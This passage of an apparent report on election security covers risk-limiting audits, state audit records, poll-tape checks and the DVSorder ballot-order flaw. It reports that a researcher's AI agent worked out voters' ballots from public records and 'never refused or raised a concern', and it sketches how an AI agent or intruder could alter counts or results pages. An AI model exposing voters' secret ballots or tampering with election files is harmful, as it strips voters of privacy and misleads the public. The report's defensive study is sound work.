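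They propose to replace most of that counting with a statistical test. Staff estimate the size of each batch by weighing it or measuring the height of the stack, which might be accurate to within 10%. This is enough to expose a grossly false batch size from the scanner. Staff then choose batches at random, count the ballots in those by hand and compare the counts with the scanner's. If all of them match closely, the scanner's batch sizes are probably good enough to use as the manifest. The auditors subtract the small chance of being fooled at this stage from the overall risk limit, so the final guarantee is unchanged.

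In the paper's model, the total time for a comparison audit in California with a 3% margin falls by a factor of about 438, and the time for a polling audit by a factor of about 27. These figures depend on assumptions about how long each task takes, and the saving would be smaller where staff already count the ballots for another reason, such as when opening mail envelopes. Even so, a saving this large would remove one of the main practical objections to these audits.

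The same paper describes a way to run comparison audits on ballots from polling-place scanners. Some scanners can print a random identifier on each ballot as the voter feeds it in. Finding the ballot with a particular identifier would mean searching an unsorted box, so staff instead draw a ballot at random, read its identifier and look up the matching record.

This creates a new way to cheat. A hostile scanner could print the same identifier on many ballots, leaving spare records that match no ballot, which the attacker could fill with false votes. Auditors therefore check the sample for repeated identifiers. Duplicates turn up even in fairly small samples, for the same reason that a group of 23 people probably includes two who share a birthday. In Connecticut, with about 1.7 million ballots and a 1% margin, the method requires sampling 55% fewer ballots than the best ballot-polling methods.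 The advantage disappears when the margin is wide, and the method does not work where scanners cannot print identifiers.

### Auditing a parliamentary majority

Auditing each seat in a parliament separately can be very expensive, because some are bound to be close. In *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities*, Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic (2026) test only whether the winning party really won enough seats to govern.

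The main example is India's 2014 election, in which the Bharatiya Janata Party won 282 of 543 seats. It needed 272 for a majority, so the majority could be false only if at least 11 of those 282 results were wrong. The auditors keep a running product for each seat and multiply the 11 smallest. If their combined product reaches 20, the auditors have confirmed the majority at a 5% risk limit. Strong evidence in some of the 11 seats can make up for weak evidence in others, so no single close seat can delay the audit.

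In simulated polling audits, confirming all 282 seats took roughly 250 million of the about 282 million ballots cast in them. Confirming only the majority typically took a few hundred thousand. The order in which auditors sampled the seats also mattered. A strategy that always concentrated on the seats with the weakest evidence needed about 400,000 ballots when every result was right, but 3.8 million when five were false, because it kept sampling seats that the BJP had really lost. Strategies that gave up on seats they were unlikely to confirm did much better.

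The method suits countries where one party, or an alliance declared in advance, wins outright. It doesn't help when parties negotiate a coalition after the vote, because nobody knows which majority to check while the ballots are still available. It also leaves individual members' seats unconfirmed, though Freestone and colleagues note that officials could confirm the majority first and then check the individual seats.

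Audits can require large samples in countries that allocate seats in proportion to the national vote, because small margins can decide seats. In Israel, a few thousand votes can move a seat from one group of parties to another. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) calculated that confirming every seat in the 2020 election would have required examining 35% of the ballots, even with an efficient method that compares batch totals. The 2021 election would have required 85%, largely because one seat depended on a margin of 367 ballots.

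## How audits have been carried out

Before drawing a sample, officials have to check that the stored ballots are complete and that nobody has tampered with them. States that run risk-limiting audits differ more in how they do these checks than in their statistical methods.

### Checks before the sample

Staff start with reconciliation, comparing the number of voters with the number of ballots, as officials do in the canvass. How much a gap matters depends on the margin. If 40,000 people voted and staff can find 39,990 ballots, the ten missing ones could reverse a lead of eight but not a lead of 2,000. A surplus is more worrying, because somebody may have added ballots.

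Staff then prepare the ballot manifest, which should come from their own count of the ballots in each container and not from the voting system. Georgia may fall short of this. The Carter Center's *Georgia 2024 General Risk-Limiting Audit* (2025) reports that counties confirm their ballot totals against the system's figures. The Center's nine observers watched the audit in four counties.

Comparing the two numbers can still reveal missing ballots. In 2022, hand counts in two Georgia counties came up 20 and 44 ballots short. Recounts confirmed the shortages, and staff found the missing ballots stuck inside the scanners.

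Auditors count a listed ballot that they can't find as a vote for the runner-up, so enough missing ballots can stop them from confirming a result. Suppose Alice leads Bob by 300 votes and a box of 200 ballots has disappeared. If the machines counted all 200 for Alice, changing them to votes for Bob would take 200 from her total and add 200 to his. She would then trail by 100, and the audit could not confirm her win. If 50 ballots were missing, she would still lead by at least 200, and the audit could go ahead with a larger sample.

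If staff find ballots in storage that are not on the manifest, they have to correct it before the draw.

Forsyth County, Georgia, documented its ballots' chain of custody cheaply and effectively in 2024. Staff emptied the early-voting scanners every night and packed the ballots in envelopes of a few hundred, each with a numbered seal. On audit day, one person read out the seal number and another wrote it down and read it back. After counting, they resealed each envelope and recorded the new number.

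Fulton County left ballots in sealed bags of about 1,500, which kept them secure until audit day. Staff then opened all the bags from one scanner, combined the contents and divided the loose ballots among 16 counting teams. The custody record stopped at the check-in table. The Carter Center found the audit orderly and saw no sign of tampering, but warned that ballots handled this way could go missing in a tense, crowded count.

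Someone should check the seals against the logs before the sample is drawn, while there is time to decide what a broken seal means. A sample cannot settle the contest if the containers in doubt hold enough ballots to change the outcome. Georgia's rules require a log of seal numbers before and after the hand count, according to Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws*. The critics Greenhalgh and Jefferson (2025) say in *Don't just trust, always verify* that the state does not check custody and ballot numbers before the audit begins.

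The draw of precincts to audit also needs protection from insiders. In Cuyahoga County, Ohio, workers privately counted precincts after the 2004 election and then chose ones with no discrepancies for the official audit, which spared them a full hand count. A court convicted two of the workers, but the convictions were later overturned on a technicality.

### A false result in Antrim County

Early on 4 November 2020, Antrim County, Michigan, posted results showing Joe Biden about 3,000 votes ahead. People noticed at once because the county is strongly Republican. Staff had changed some ballot layouts in October but had not updated every scanner to match. When the election management system combined the totals, it credited some votes to the wrong candidates.

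The printed poll tapes were correct, so officials could use them to fix the totals. The corrected result gave Donald Trump 9,748 votes and Biden 5,960. Claims spread that the machines had been designed to switch votes, and in December officials counted every presidential ballot by hand. They found 9,759 votes for Trump and 5,959 for Biden, which changed the margin by 12 votes.

Halderman later examined the system for the state and traced the false result to human mistakes. The hand count had already settled who won. It did not depend on knowing the cause of the error, so it would have worked equally well if an AI agent had altered the same files.

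Antrim's error was easy to see because it was large, but a smaller one may go unnoticed unless somebody looks for it. In 2022, the voting system in Monmouth County, New Jersey, counted several precincts twice, and officials certified the losing candidate as the winner. They discovered the mistake months later, as Greenhalgh and Jefferson recount.

### Colorado, Georgia and Virginia

Colorado has the longest record. It authorised pilots in 2009, held the first in Arapahoe County in 2013 and has audited every statewide election since 2017. Nearly all its voters mark mailed ballots by hand, and central scanners read them in batches, so most counties can use ballot comparison.

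Colorado officials rolled dice for the random seed on 17 November 2025 and finished the audit two days later, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2025). They audited one statewide contest and one contest in each county that uses voting machines. County boards then had a week to approve their totals, and recounts came before state certification. If the first sample is inconclusive, the state can order more rounds of auditing or a full recount, according to The Colorado Sun.

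The 2026 audit ended on 19 November, again before the county boards approved their totals, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026). The state says it has never found a discrepancy caused by voting equipment failing to work as intended. That does not rule out discrepancies with human causes, such as a worker misreading a mark, which any large audit will produce.

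Georgia's first statewide audit became a full hand count because the 2020 presidential margin was about 0.3% and finding individual ballots would have taken longer than counting them all. Teams in all 159 counties sorted just over five million ballots between 11 and 19 November, according to VotingWorks' *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020). They confirmed that Biden had won, with a margin of 12,284 votes. That margin differed from the machine count's by about 500 votes, or 0.0099% of the votes, and the total number of votes differed by 0.1053%.

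The hand count also exposed mistakes unrelated to hacking. Floyd County found about 2,600 ballots that staff had never scanned, and Fayette County found a memory card whose votes nobody had uploaded.

Since 2022, Georgia has sampled whole batches and compared each one with the scanner's subtotal. The table shows the full count and four of the later audits.

| Election | Contests audited | Batches counted by hand | Agreement with the machines |
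|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | President | All 41,881 | Total votes within 0.1053% |
| November 2024 | President | 442 | 381 batches matched exactly |
| November 2025 | One public service commissioner | 355 | 351 batches matched exactly |
| June 2026 runoff | US Senate (Republican), lieutenant governor (Democratic) | 401 | Over 99.99% |
| November 2026 | 20 contests | 600 | 99.98% of votes checked |

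The 2024 figures come from the Georgia Secretary of State's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024). The next two rows come from later announcements by the same office, *Raffensperger* (2025) and *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026).

Georgia's November 2026 audits covered all 14 congressional seats, the five top statewide races and one lesser office. Officials used a 5% risk limit, slightly stricter than the 6% the law allowed that year. The 600 batches held 1,050,204 ballots, according to Focal News, and about 300 of the 1.5 million votes checked did not match. Tagami (2026) reported in *It's official* that the audits ended on 18 November and that the secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, had certified the results by 21 November.

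Virginia's November 2025 audit was much smaller. The state board randomly selected one of 84 eligible House of Delegates districts, and officials in Norfolk and Chesapeake pulled 114 ballots, according to the Virginia Department of Elections' *November 2025 Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2026). Because both cities contain several districts, 82 of those ballots did not include the contest. The other 32 split 29 to 3 for the reported winner, Bonita Anthony, who had a margin of 61 points.

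For this sample, the BRAVO running product is about 59,000, and a 10% risk limit requires only 10. The work took two and a half hours and finished 11 days before certification. A lopsided contest in a single district takes little work to audit, but this contest was also the least likely to need an audit.

Virginia's 2024 audits show that auditing whole batches can require checking far more ballots than auditing individual ones. Officials checked the statewide US Senate race with 1,878 individual ballots. For one congressional district, they checked 19 whole batches containing 137,627 ballots, according to the Virginia Department of Elections' *Risk-limiting Audits*. The races had different margins, but not different enough to explain checking 73 times as many ballots. Batches take less time per ballot, though, because officials don't have to find individual ballots.

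### How many states require them

As of August 2026, seven states required risk-limiting audits and 36 required traditional ones, according to the MIT Election Lab. A traditional audit checks a fixed share of ballots, precincts or machines, usually regardless of how close the contest was. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Election Audits Across the United States* (2025) reports that there is no national audit standard.

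The Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits*, a tracker of state election laws, gives a higher count, listing 16 states that conduct these audits. The lower count probably includes only states that require them. MIT's explainer also counts seven states that have adopted the audits, six that have run pilots and three that let officials choose them, for a total of 16.

In a federal survey, about 30% of states and territories reported conducting a risk-limiting audit in 2024, while 24% of the states that answered a separate question reported requiring one, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Errata Note* (2026). Colorado, Georgia and Rhode Island had answered the audit questions incorrectly, and their corrections raised the share of states and territories reporting any audit of the vote count from about 66% to 71%.

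Traditional audits have found few discrepancies. Wisconsin officials hand-counted 327,230 ballots from 2024, nearly a tenth of the state's total, and found five errors, all made by people, according to PBS Wisconsin. North Carolina's *Post Election Audit Report March 2026* (2026) found identical hand and machine counts in 195 of 200 samples. Most of the differences came from voters using check marks instead of filling in the bubble, or from hand-counting mistakes.

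Such audits are good at finding faults that affect many machines, but much weaker against an attacker who needs to change only a few precincts in a close race. Suppose a county has 200 precincts with 500 ballots each, and Alice beats Bob by 1,000 votes. An attacker could tie the race by switching 100 votes from Alice to Bob in each of five precincts. Officials who count 2% of precincts would check four, with only about a 10% chance of picking an altered one. A risk-limiting audit with a 5% risk limit would have at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count.

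### Whether these audits deserve the name

Greenhalgh and Jefferson reviewed the audits that seven swing states held after the 2024 election. They concluded that Georgia, Pennsylvania and Nevada claim to run risk-limiting audits but that none meets the requirements. Some of their criticisms are more serious than others, and they said they did not think any result was wrong.

One weakness of these audits is that they cover too few contests. Pennsylvania's risk-limiting audit covered only the race for state treasurer, which officials drew at random, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *November 5, 2024, Risk-Limiting Audit Report*. That audit would probably have exposed a general fault in the scanners, but not software that altered only the presidential votes on the same ballots. Choosing a contest at random after the election helps, because an attacker cannot know which one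 to leave alone, but the odds still favour the attacker. If someone had altered three of Virginia's 84 eligible districts in 2025, the chance of the audit selecting one of them would have been about one in 28.

Georgia has since gone from two audited contests to 20, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia’s secretary of state touts vote audits ahead of midterms* (2026). But when Democrats took control of the state House in November 2026, the law did not require an audit of any House race, though counties could choose to run one. Political leaders also choose by majority vote which lesser statewide office to audit, though a dice roll would be fairer and harder to question.

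An audit that ends after certification usually comes too late to change the result. Michigan audits after certification and took nearly a year to publish its report on the 2024 election, according to The Answer Detroit's *State declares 2024 election secure; critics call audit ‘flawed’*. Nevada does not require its audit to finish before certification. Virginia announced its audit of the 2020 election in March 2021, but state law now requires the audit before certification.

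A full hand count also has to be able to replace the machine result. Nevada's audit does not allow this, according to Greenhalgh and Jefferson. Georgia's law doesn't address the question, and in 2020 the state kept the machine totals as its official result after the hand count. Both counts produced the same winner, but if they hadn't, the state would have had to go to court or improvise in the days before certification.

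Some audits also fail to check machine counts against the paper independently. Pennsylvania lets counties carry out a separate 2% audit by running ballots through a different scanner, which may share the original's faults. In Fulton and Paulding counties, staff recounted by hand until their totals matched the machine's, which treated the machine count as correct when the audit was meant to check it. A state can instead enter the hand tally, including any differences from the machine count, and use the software to calculate whether the evidence is strong enough to confirm the result.

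Georgia has described differences between the counts as within "an expected margin of error", which Greenhalgh and Jefferson criticize because nobody defined the margin. They are right that such a margin has no place in the statistics. The harm is probably small if the audit software received the true hand tallies, because the software would have allowed for the differences.

Marking devices are the hardest problem because no audit of the printouts can show whether they matched the voters' choices. These devices produced about 5 million of Georgia's 5.25 million ballots in 2024, and most Nevadans who vote in person use touchscreens. Georgia also audits ballot images, but that audit has the same limit. For the May 2026 primary, Enhanced Voting's *Ballot Image Audit Report* (2026) lists discrepancies on 16 of 2,038,067 machine-printed ballots and 143 of 43,833 hand-marked ones. The 2024 image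 audit missed more than 1,600 miscounted votes in a local contest in Sumter County.

Georgia Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger said in May that the state's audit process is designed to catch any error large enough to change an outcome, according to News From The States' *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election* (2026). That is a fair description for counting errors, but the audit doesn't cover printing errors. Pennsylvania's top election official, Al Schmidt, called his state's two audits "statistical proof" that the 2024 results were accurate, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Post-Election Audits Confirm Accuracy of 2024 General Election*. That claim is too strong, because one audit examined the treasurer's race and the other used a fixed 2% sample.

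Georgia's 2026 audits are better than the ones Greenhalgh and Jefferson reviewed, and it is reasonable to call them risk-limiting checks of the scanners. They would limit the risk of a wrong winner if most voters marked ballots by hand, counties built their manifests independently and the law made a full hand count binding. The term "risk-limiting" fits Nevada's audit less well, because the audit may end after certification and cannot change the result. Colorado's audit comes closest to a textbook risk-limiting audit.

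States also need other people's cooperation to carry out audits. In Arizona, the political parties supply the hand counters, and in 2024 two counties held no audit because party chairs did not name enough counters.

### Counting every ballot by hand

Some activists and legislators want to drop scanners and count every ballot by hand. This would remove the counting software that an AI agent could attack, and observers could follow the count without knowing statistics. For American elections, though, hand counting would usually be slower and less accurate.

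VotingWorks, citing earlier research, gives the normal difference between hand and machine counts as 1.0 to 1.5%. The difference in Georgia's 2020 hand count was much smaller, probably because teams counted one contest on mostly printed ballots, and because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Stephen Ansolabehere, Barry Burden and colleagues compared the first counts in two statewide Wisconsin races with the recounts and found that the scanners' original totals were, on average, more accurate than the original hand counts. The Wisconsin towns that count by hand are mostly small, so the comparison is imperfect, but it does not support the idea that people count more reliably than scanners.

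Large batches are hard to count by hand. In 2024, Fulton County's second count of a batch of 5,395 ballots was off by two. Teams counted a third time, and supervisors then gave part of the batch to other teams. The audit of 14,057 ballots ran into a second day, mainly because the county insisted on an exact match. The Carter Center recommends sorting ballots into stacks of ten, with two people checking each one, so that mistakes show up early.

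Time and money are larger obstacles, because American ballots are long. In 2023 officials in Mohave County, Arizona, tested a hand count on 850 ballots. They made 46 errors and needed about three minutes per ballot. At that speed the county's 105,000 ballots from 2020 would have taken its test team 657 working days, and officials put the cost of a full count at more than $1.1 million. More teams would shorten the count, but the county would have to recruit and train them.

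Hand counting works better where voters make one choice. In February 2017 the Dutch interior minister announced that officials would not use software to calculate the result of the March parliamentary election, after researchers had criticised its security. The Netherlands had already replaced voting computers with paper ballots counted by hand at polling stations, so the decision mainly affected how officials added up the local totals. More than ten million people voted, and provisional results were ready the next morning. An American county with 40 contests on the ballot could not copy this, but it could add up its poll tapes by hand for the main races, which would catch an error like Antrim's.

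### When a contest is too close to sample

Sampling saves work only if finding and reading a few ballots takes less time than counting every ballot. Suppose a team needs two minutes to find and read one randomly drawn ballot, and five seconds per ballot to sort and count a single contest in order. Finding and reading one ballot then takes as long as counting 24. A county could substitute its own timings, but two minutes seems realistic given Virginia's pace of 114 ballots in two and a half hours.

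In a county of 100,000 ballots, sampling is worthwhile up to about 4,200 ballots. The table shows roughly what that threshold means for each method at a 5% risk limit.

| Margin | Ballot polling, average | Ballot comparison, no discrepancies | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 votes (10%) | 608 | 61 | Either kind of sample |
| 1,000 votes (1%) | About 60,000 | About 620 | Comparison, or a full count if records aren't linked |
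| 200 votes (0.2%) | More than the whole county | About 3,100 | Comparison, narrowly |
| 50 votes (0.05%) | More than the whole county | About 12,000 | Full hand count |

With these timings, ballot polling stops saving work when the margin is below about four points, and ballot comparison when it is below about 0.15 points. A few discrepancies would raise the threshold for ballot comparison, because each one adds more ballots to the sample when the margin is small.

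Sampling is worthwhile at narrower margins in statewide contests than in smaller ones, because the number of ballots needed hardly depends on how many people voted. With five million ballots, a polling audit would save work down to a margin of about half a percentage point. Georgia's 2020 margin was about half that, and a polling audit would have needed roughly 900,000 individually drawn ballots on average, so counting all five million in order was quicker. A comparison audit would have needed about 2,400, but Georgia's polling-place scanners did not produce records that staff could match to single ballots.

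Sampling saves little work in small local contests. If 800 people vote for a town council seat, a polling audit could need most of the ballots even with a ten-point margin, and two people can count all 800 in little more than an hour. Officials can therefore plan to sample the large contests and set aside a day to count the smallest and closest ones in full.

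## Publishing results that outsiders can check

A hand check of the paper ballots shows whether the scanners counted correctly. But the public learns the result from a website, and the totals reach it through a memory stick and the office's election management system. A mistake or an intruder could change them on the way. Anyone who has seen the poll tapes can catch such a change, with no special access and very little training.

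### Comparing poll tapes with published totals

Appel (2026), in *Publish the Poll Tapes*, divides the count into three stages. A scanner adds up the votes in the polling place, the totals go to the central office, and a computer there combines them. The scanner prints its totals on a poll tape at the end of the first stage, and a hacker who later takes over the central computer cannot change that printout. The tape can therefore expose errors in the other two stages, which Appel considers less secure and more error-prone than the scanning. Poll workers sign the tape, and in some places party observers do too.

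Suppose a county has three precincts, and someone alters the figures for one of them in the election management system after the polls close.

| Precinct | Alice, poll tape | Bob, poll tape | Alice, published | Bob, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 412 | 388 | 412 | 388 |
| Centre | 530 | 470 | 500 | 500 |
| South | 295 | 365 | 295 | 365 |
| Total | 1,237 | 1,223 | 1,207 | 1,253 |

According to the tapes, Alice won by 14 votes, but the county's website shows Bob ahead by 46. The intruder moved only 30 votes and left the number of ballots at 2,460, so the canvass would find that the number of ballots matched the number of voters. A volunteer with a photograph of the Centre tape would see the problem in a minute. If the intruder had altered only the county total, people could detect the change without the tapes, because the published precinct figures would not add up to the total.

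If Centre's scanner misread 30 of Alice's ballots as votes for Bob, the tape and the website would both show 500 votes for each candidate, and comparing them would not show the error. Only a hand count of the ballots would reveal that Alice had won.

Poll tapes have exposed errors. In one of Rush Holt's early races for Congress, the county clerk's election-night report had his opponent winning. Holt's volunteers had copied the figures from machines in almost every precinct, and these showed that an error in transcribing one precinct's results was larger than the margin. In Shelby County, Tennessee, in 2015, a photographed tape showed 546 votes where the county had published 330, and an investigation then found 1,001 dropped votes.

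The largest case was Venezuela's presidential election in 2024. Nicolás Maduro claimed to have won 51.2% of the vote, but opposition volunteers had collected copies of the tapes from 80% of polling places, and these showed Edmundo González with 67%. Maduro began a new term anyway. Outsiders can use the tapes to prove that a total is false, but only someone with the power to correct it can do so.

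### Who can do it, and how

American political parties sent volunteers to witness precinct results for more than a century, but many local parties no longer do. Some counties lean so heavily towards one party that the other cannot find enough volunteers. Nonpartisan groups such as Scrutineers and America Counts now do some of this work.

Any member of the public can witness the tapes in at least 30 states, according to the last of Appel's three articles for Princeton CITP, while other states have tighter rules. North Carolina's law, among the clearest, allows anyone to witness the count "at any level" provided they don't interfere, as quoted in the State Board of Elections' *Numbered Memo 2022-14* (2022). In Nevada, *NRS 293B.330* (2020) requires machines that record votes electronically to print their totals for each candidate at closing.

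People who are allowed to watch are not always allowed to take pictures. *SCRUTINEER volunteers take videos of poll tapes on election night* (Puri, 2026), published the day before the midterms, encouraged readers to photograph the tapes "where allowed". The Carter Center (2020) compiled each state's observation rules, but some dated from the pandemic, so volunteers should check them against current law.

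The most practical advice comes from Indivisible Ventura, a progressive activist group in California. Its *what the heck is a poll tape* (2020) tells volunteers to write to the election official beforehand, attach the relevant statute, and ask the official to alert the precinct staff. Volunteers then divide up the polling places and either arrive within ten minutes of closing time or come afterwards to photograph the tape on the door. The job takes about an hour, according to the group's *Poll tape draft*, and people in other states can compare the photographs with the published results.

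Volunteers don't have to reach every polling place. Suppose a county has 200 precincts and an intruder alters the published figures for five. If volunteers photograph the tapes from 40 precincts chosen at random, they have about a two-thirds chance of catching at least one of the five. The choice has to be random, or at least unpredictable. Indivisible Ventura suggests starting with densely populated areas when there are too many polling places to cover. That is efficient, but an intruder who knew this could alter rural precincts instead.

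Vote centres make it harder to compare tapes with published precinct totals, because a vote centre's tape mixes votes from many precincts and a precinct's total may include early votes cast at several sites. Offices can solve this by publishing results for each location as well as each precinct. Dallas County, Texas, posts its results tapes next to the server's results by location, along with the tapes that show each counter at zero before voting. Tapes are much more useful before certification, but the folders are dated April 2026 and the turnout files beside them November 2024, so the county may have posted these copies long after the result was final.

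Appel wants every office to post scans of the signed tapes on its results website, as Tarrant and Wichita counties in Texas already do. This is cheap and saves volunteers most of the travel. The scans shouldn't replace volunteers entirely, because an intruder who controls the website could also replace the scans. AI can now produce a convincing photograph of a tape that never existed, so when a photograph and the official figure disagree, the signed original should settle it. Most states require offices to keep the tapes.

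Poll tapes also can't reveal ballots that no eligible voter cast. As a separate check for these, Georgia requires each county to publicly report how the number of ballots in each precinct compares with the number of people credited with voting. Fulton County's *Reconciliation Report November 5 2024 General Election* (2024), for example, lists 1,256 ballots and 1,252 credited voters in one precinct and briefly explains the difference. The reports are due within 30 days after certification, so they can help investigators but may come too late for a losing candidate.

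### When detailed results reveal votes

Some election offices publish cast-vote records as well as totals. These records show the votes on each ballot, so anyone can add up the results. Alaska, Georgia and Maryland release them, as do counties such as San Francisco and El Paso County, Colorado. Officials in Indiana, Missouri and South Carolina have refused to, partly for fear of exposing how people voted.

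*Privacy Violations in Election Results* (Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse, 2025) measures that risk for the 2020 general election in Maricopa County, Arizona, where nearly 2.1 million people voted. A vote is exposed when everyone in a published group made the same choice. If all ten in-person voters in a precinct chose the same presidential candidate, the public list of who voted shows how each of them voted. The researchers counted the voters who would have at least one choice exposed across a ballot of about 60 contests.

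| What the county publishes | Voters exposed | Share of all voters |
|---|---|---|
| Totals by precinct | 19 | 0.0009% |
| Totals by precinct and voting method (its usual practice) | 1,088 | 0.05% |
| Every cast-vote record | 3,492 | 0.17% |

Publishing every ballot record revealed the votes of about three times as many people as the county's usual reports did, though the number was very small in both cases. For another 2,798 voters, one neighbour could work out how they had voted, because that neighbour was the only person in their group who had voted differently.

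Nearly all exposed votes come from results reported for small groups, because everyone in a small group is more likely to have chosen the same candidate. In a contest that splits 70% to 30%, five voters have about a 17% chance of all choosing the same candidate, compared with about one in 44,000 for 30 voters. Provisional ballots were only 0.3% of Maricopa's ballots but nearly half of those with an exposed vote, because the county reported them separately. Poll tapes from very small polling places can expose votes in the same way.

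These figures assume that the order of the records gives nothing away. In 2022, researchers found that on some scanners it did.

### DVSorder

Scanners give each ballot's record a number, which is supposed to be random so that nobody can tell who cast the ballot. *DVSorder* (Crimmins, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) showed that anyone could use the numbers assigned by Dominion's polling-place scanners to work out the order of voting. Someone who also knew when a person voted might identify that person's ballot. The flaw doesn't let anyone change a vote.

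Parts of 21 states used the scanners, and at least 11 states had already put vulnerable records online. An attacker needs only public data, so officials cannot detect the attack. The flaw persisted through at least 11 versions of three products, even though federal and state regulators had repeatedly certified them. Dominion's larger central scanners, which usually count mail ballots, number the ballots in sequence. That is safe if the ballots are well mixed, so staff should not scan them in the order they arrived.

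Dominion wrote an update, but neither the company nor the federal agencies responsible effectively warned the local offices. San Francisco, for example, kept releasing vulnerable records well after the researchers announced the flaw. An update also protects only future elections, because nobody can recall the files that people have already downloaded.

### Springer's study of Georgia

*An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* used Georgia's May 2026 primary to test whether exploiting the DVSorder vulnerability still takes rare skill. For almost four years, the usual response to the vulnerability had been that hardly anyone had the skill to use it. Max Springer, who wrote the paper, is a Princeton researcher with a doctorate in applied mathematics. He does not specialize in security and had never been to Georgia. He gave an AI agent the published research and some public records,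 and the agent never refused or raised a concern. The work cost him $20 and took a few hours, where he thinks a trained programmer would once have needed weeks or months.

Springer examined 139 of Georgia's 159 counties and could recover the order of voting in 114. The order was recoverable for 1.52 million ballots, or 98.9% of those cast in person in those counties.

The order of the ballots does not by itself show who cast each one. From the two public files he started with, Springer could match about 1% of the early in-person voters he analysed to their ballots with certainty. These voters were unique in the records, such as the only Democrat to vote early in a precinct on a particular day. The share is about six times the one in Maricopa, though the two studies measured different things. Kuriwaki and colleagues had predicted that primaries would expose more people than general elections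 because turnout is lower.

Springer got much further by adding public records from individual voting sites. In Heard County, one of the state's smallest, 650 people voted early in person. Springer matched most of them to a single ballot each, and for the rest, the only possible error was a swap of ballots between two voters. He reports the same result for all 1,860 early voters at Ball Ground, a busy vote centre in Cherokee County. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that he had identified more than 2,200 people "with fair certainty".

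Gabriel Sterling, of the Georgia secretary of state's office, objected that matching voters with ballots still involves a fair amount of guessing. He has a point about the larger group, because people don't always scan their ballots in the order they checked in, and one person who leaves without voting could throw off the matches that follow. Springer reports no confirmation from the voters, which he could hardly have sought without invading their privacy further. The objection is much weaker for the 1%, where only one ballot fits each voter. Even an uncertain match can harm a voter if their employer is fairly sure how they voted and acts on it. Nobody has found evidence that anyone has used the flaw to harm voters.

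### What offices can do, and what it costs

| Response | What it does | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Install the update | Numbers future ballots safely | Georgia's estimate was $15 million; old records stay exposed |
| Store records in sorted order | Removes all trace of the order of voting | Needs new certified software |
| Clean the records before release | Hides the order from the public | The office's own files still contain it |
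| Withhold the records | Leaves outsiders nothing to analyse | Outsiders can't add up the ballots themselves |
| Combine small groups | Hides people who stand alone in the results | Slightly less detail for checking |
| Audit without linked records | Removes the need to match records to ballots | Larger samples in close contests |

The update is the obvious remedy for offices with the affected scanners, and many have installed it. Georgia's cost estimate for sending technicians to tens of thousands of touchscreens and thousands of scanners was about a seventh of what the state paid for the equipment in 2019.

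Sorting is a more robust design. If the system lists ballots by their contents, say every vote for Alice before every vote for Bob, the list looks the same whatever order people voted in. Sorting uses no random numbers that could be flawed and no secret that an AI agent could discover. A manufacturer would still have to put the change through the slow approval process for voting equipment. Sorting also wouldn't protect the only Democrat in a precinct, whose ballot stands out in any order.

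Until they have better software, offices can clean the records they publish. Crimmins and colleagues provide a tool for this. It is quick and cheap, but it doesn't protect against an insider or someone who steals the original files.

Withholding cast-vote records does less harm than it may seem. Crimmins and colleagues point out that the records are limited evidence against electronic tampering, because an intruder could falsify them and only the paper ballots would show it. Withholding them does more harm in a comparison audit, where observers need the records to check the auditors' calculations. Offices that don't want linked records can use ONEAudit, which compares ballots with batch averages, or audit a sample of ballots without using the records.

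Combining small groups probably offers the best trade-off of all these measures. In Maricopa County, reporting provisional ballots together with other ballots could have protected many of the voters at risk, with almost no loss to researchers. Merging whole polling places, however, can make it harder to check results against poll tapes. A sensible compromise is to merge only groups of fewer than about 30 voters and list the merged groups on the results page.

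### Georgia in November 2026

Georgia did not install the update before the midterms. When the State Election Board considered a measure to require it, the secretary of state's lawyer, Charlene McGowan, wrote to the board that staff were already building the ballots. Lawmakers had not provided the money, and the secretary of state's office had not asked for any in 2026.

Instead, the office sent counties a memo in July telling them to remove some of the public data that Springer had used. Sterling said this should make it impossible to match voters to ballots. The memo was a reasonable emergency measure, but it depended on 159 counties following it correctly, and it came too late for people who had voted in May. Springer studied the May primary, so his results can't show whether the memo worked in November.

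Other states were less exposed. Mark Lindeman of Verified Voting told the Associated Press (*AI could exploit a flaw in Georgia's voting equipment*, Fortune, 2026) that many places with the same scanners had installed the update and that some states do not release the records. Georgia is the only state that uses the equipment statewide, and its open-records law makes the key documents easy to get. Georgia law also guarantees voters "absolute secrecy", so a proven breach could lead to a court case.

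### Election-night websites

Most people look at the results page on election night and never see a poll tape or a cast-vote record. An attacker can alter that page without changing the vote count, as hackers tried to do in Ukraine in 2014.

Clear labels on unofficial results make ordinary changes in the totals look less suspicious. A report for Monmouth County from the State of New Jersey (2025) is a good model. It is marked "UNOFFICIAL", gives the time as 10:47 p.m., and shows that the totals included all 993 of the county's machines. It also lists 2,995 mail ballots that staff had received but not yet processed, so a reader could tell that those ballots alone could not overturn a lead of 3,000 votes. But another 17,680 mail ballots had not been returned, and some might still have been in the mail.

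Mercer County's report, also from the State of New Jersey (2025), has a disclaimer that the tally is "for informational purposes only" and is not a legal basis for contesting an election. The disclaimer protects the office but doesn't tell the public what is missing from the totals. A results page should also give the time of the next update and the date when the result becomes final.

Offices also need a way to notice when someone has altered the results page. Each time staff publish new totals, they can print the same totals directly from the election management system. A second person then compares the printout with the public page on a phone that isn't connected to the office network. This takes a few minutes and would catch large or small false results, as long as staff repeat the check between updates, because an intruder could otherwise wait until it was over to alter the page. If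 the state also publishes the county's figures, staff can compare those as well.

If the figures differ, the office should save a copy of the altered page for investigators and replace the page with a short notice. Staff then have to give the correct totals by a route that doesn't depend on the website, such as reading the signed printout to reporters at the office and over the phone line that voters already know. They should confirm that the intruder got no further before adding to the notice that the paper ballots and the official count are separate from the website. Reporters and party observers can check the printout against their own photographs of the poll tapes, which a break-in to the website could not have altered.

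## Dividing the work between local and central bodies

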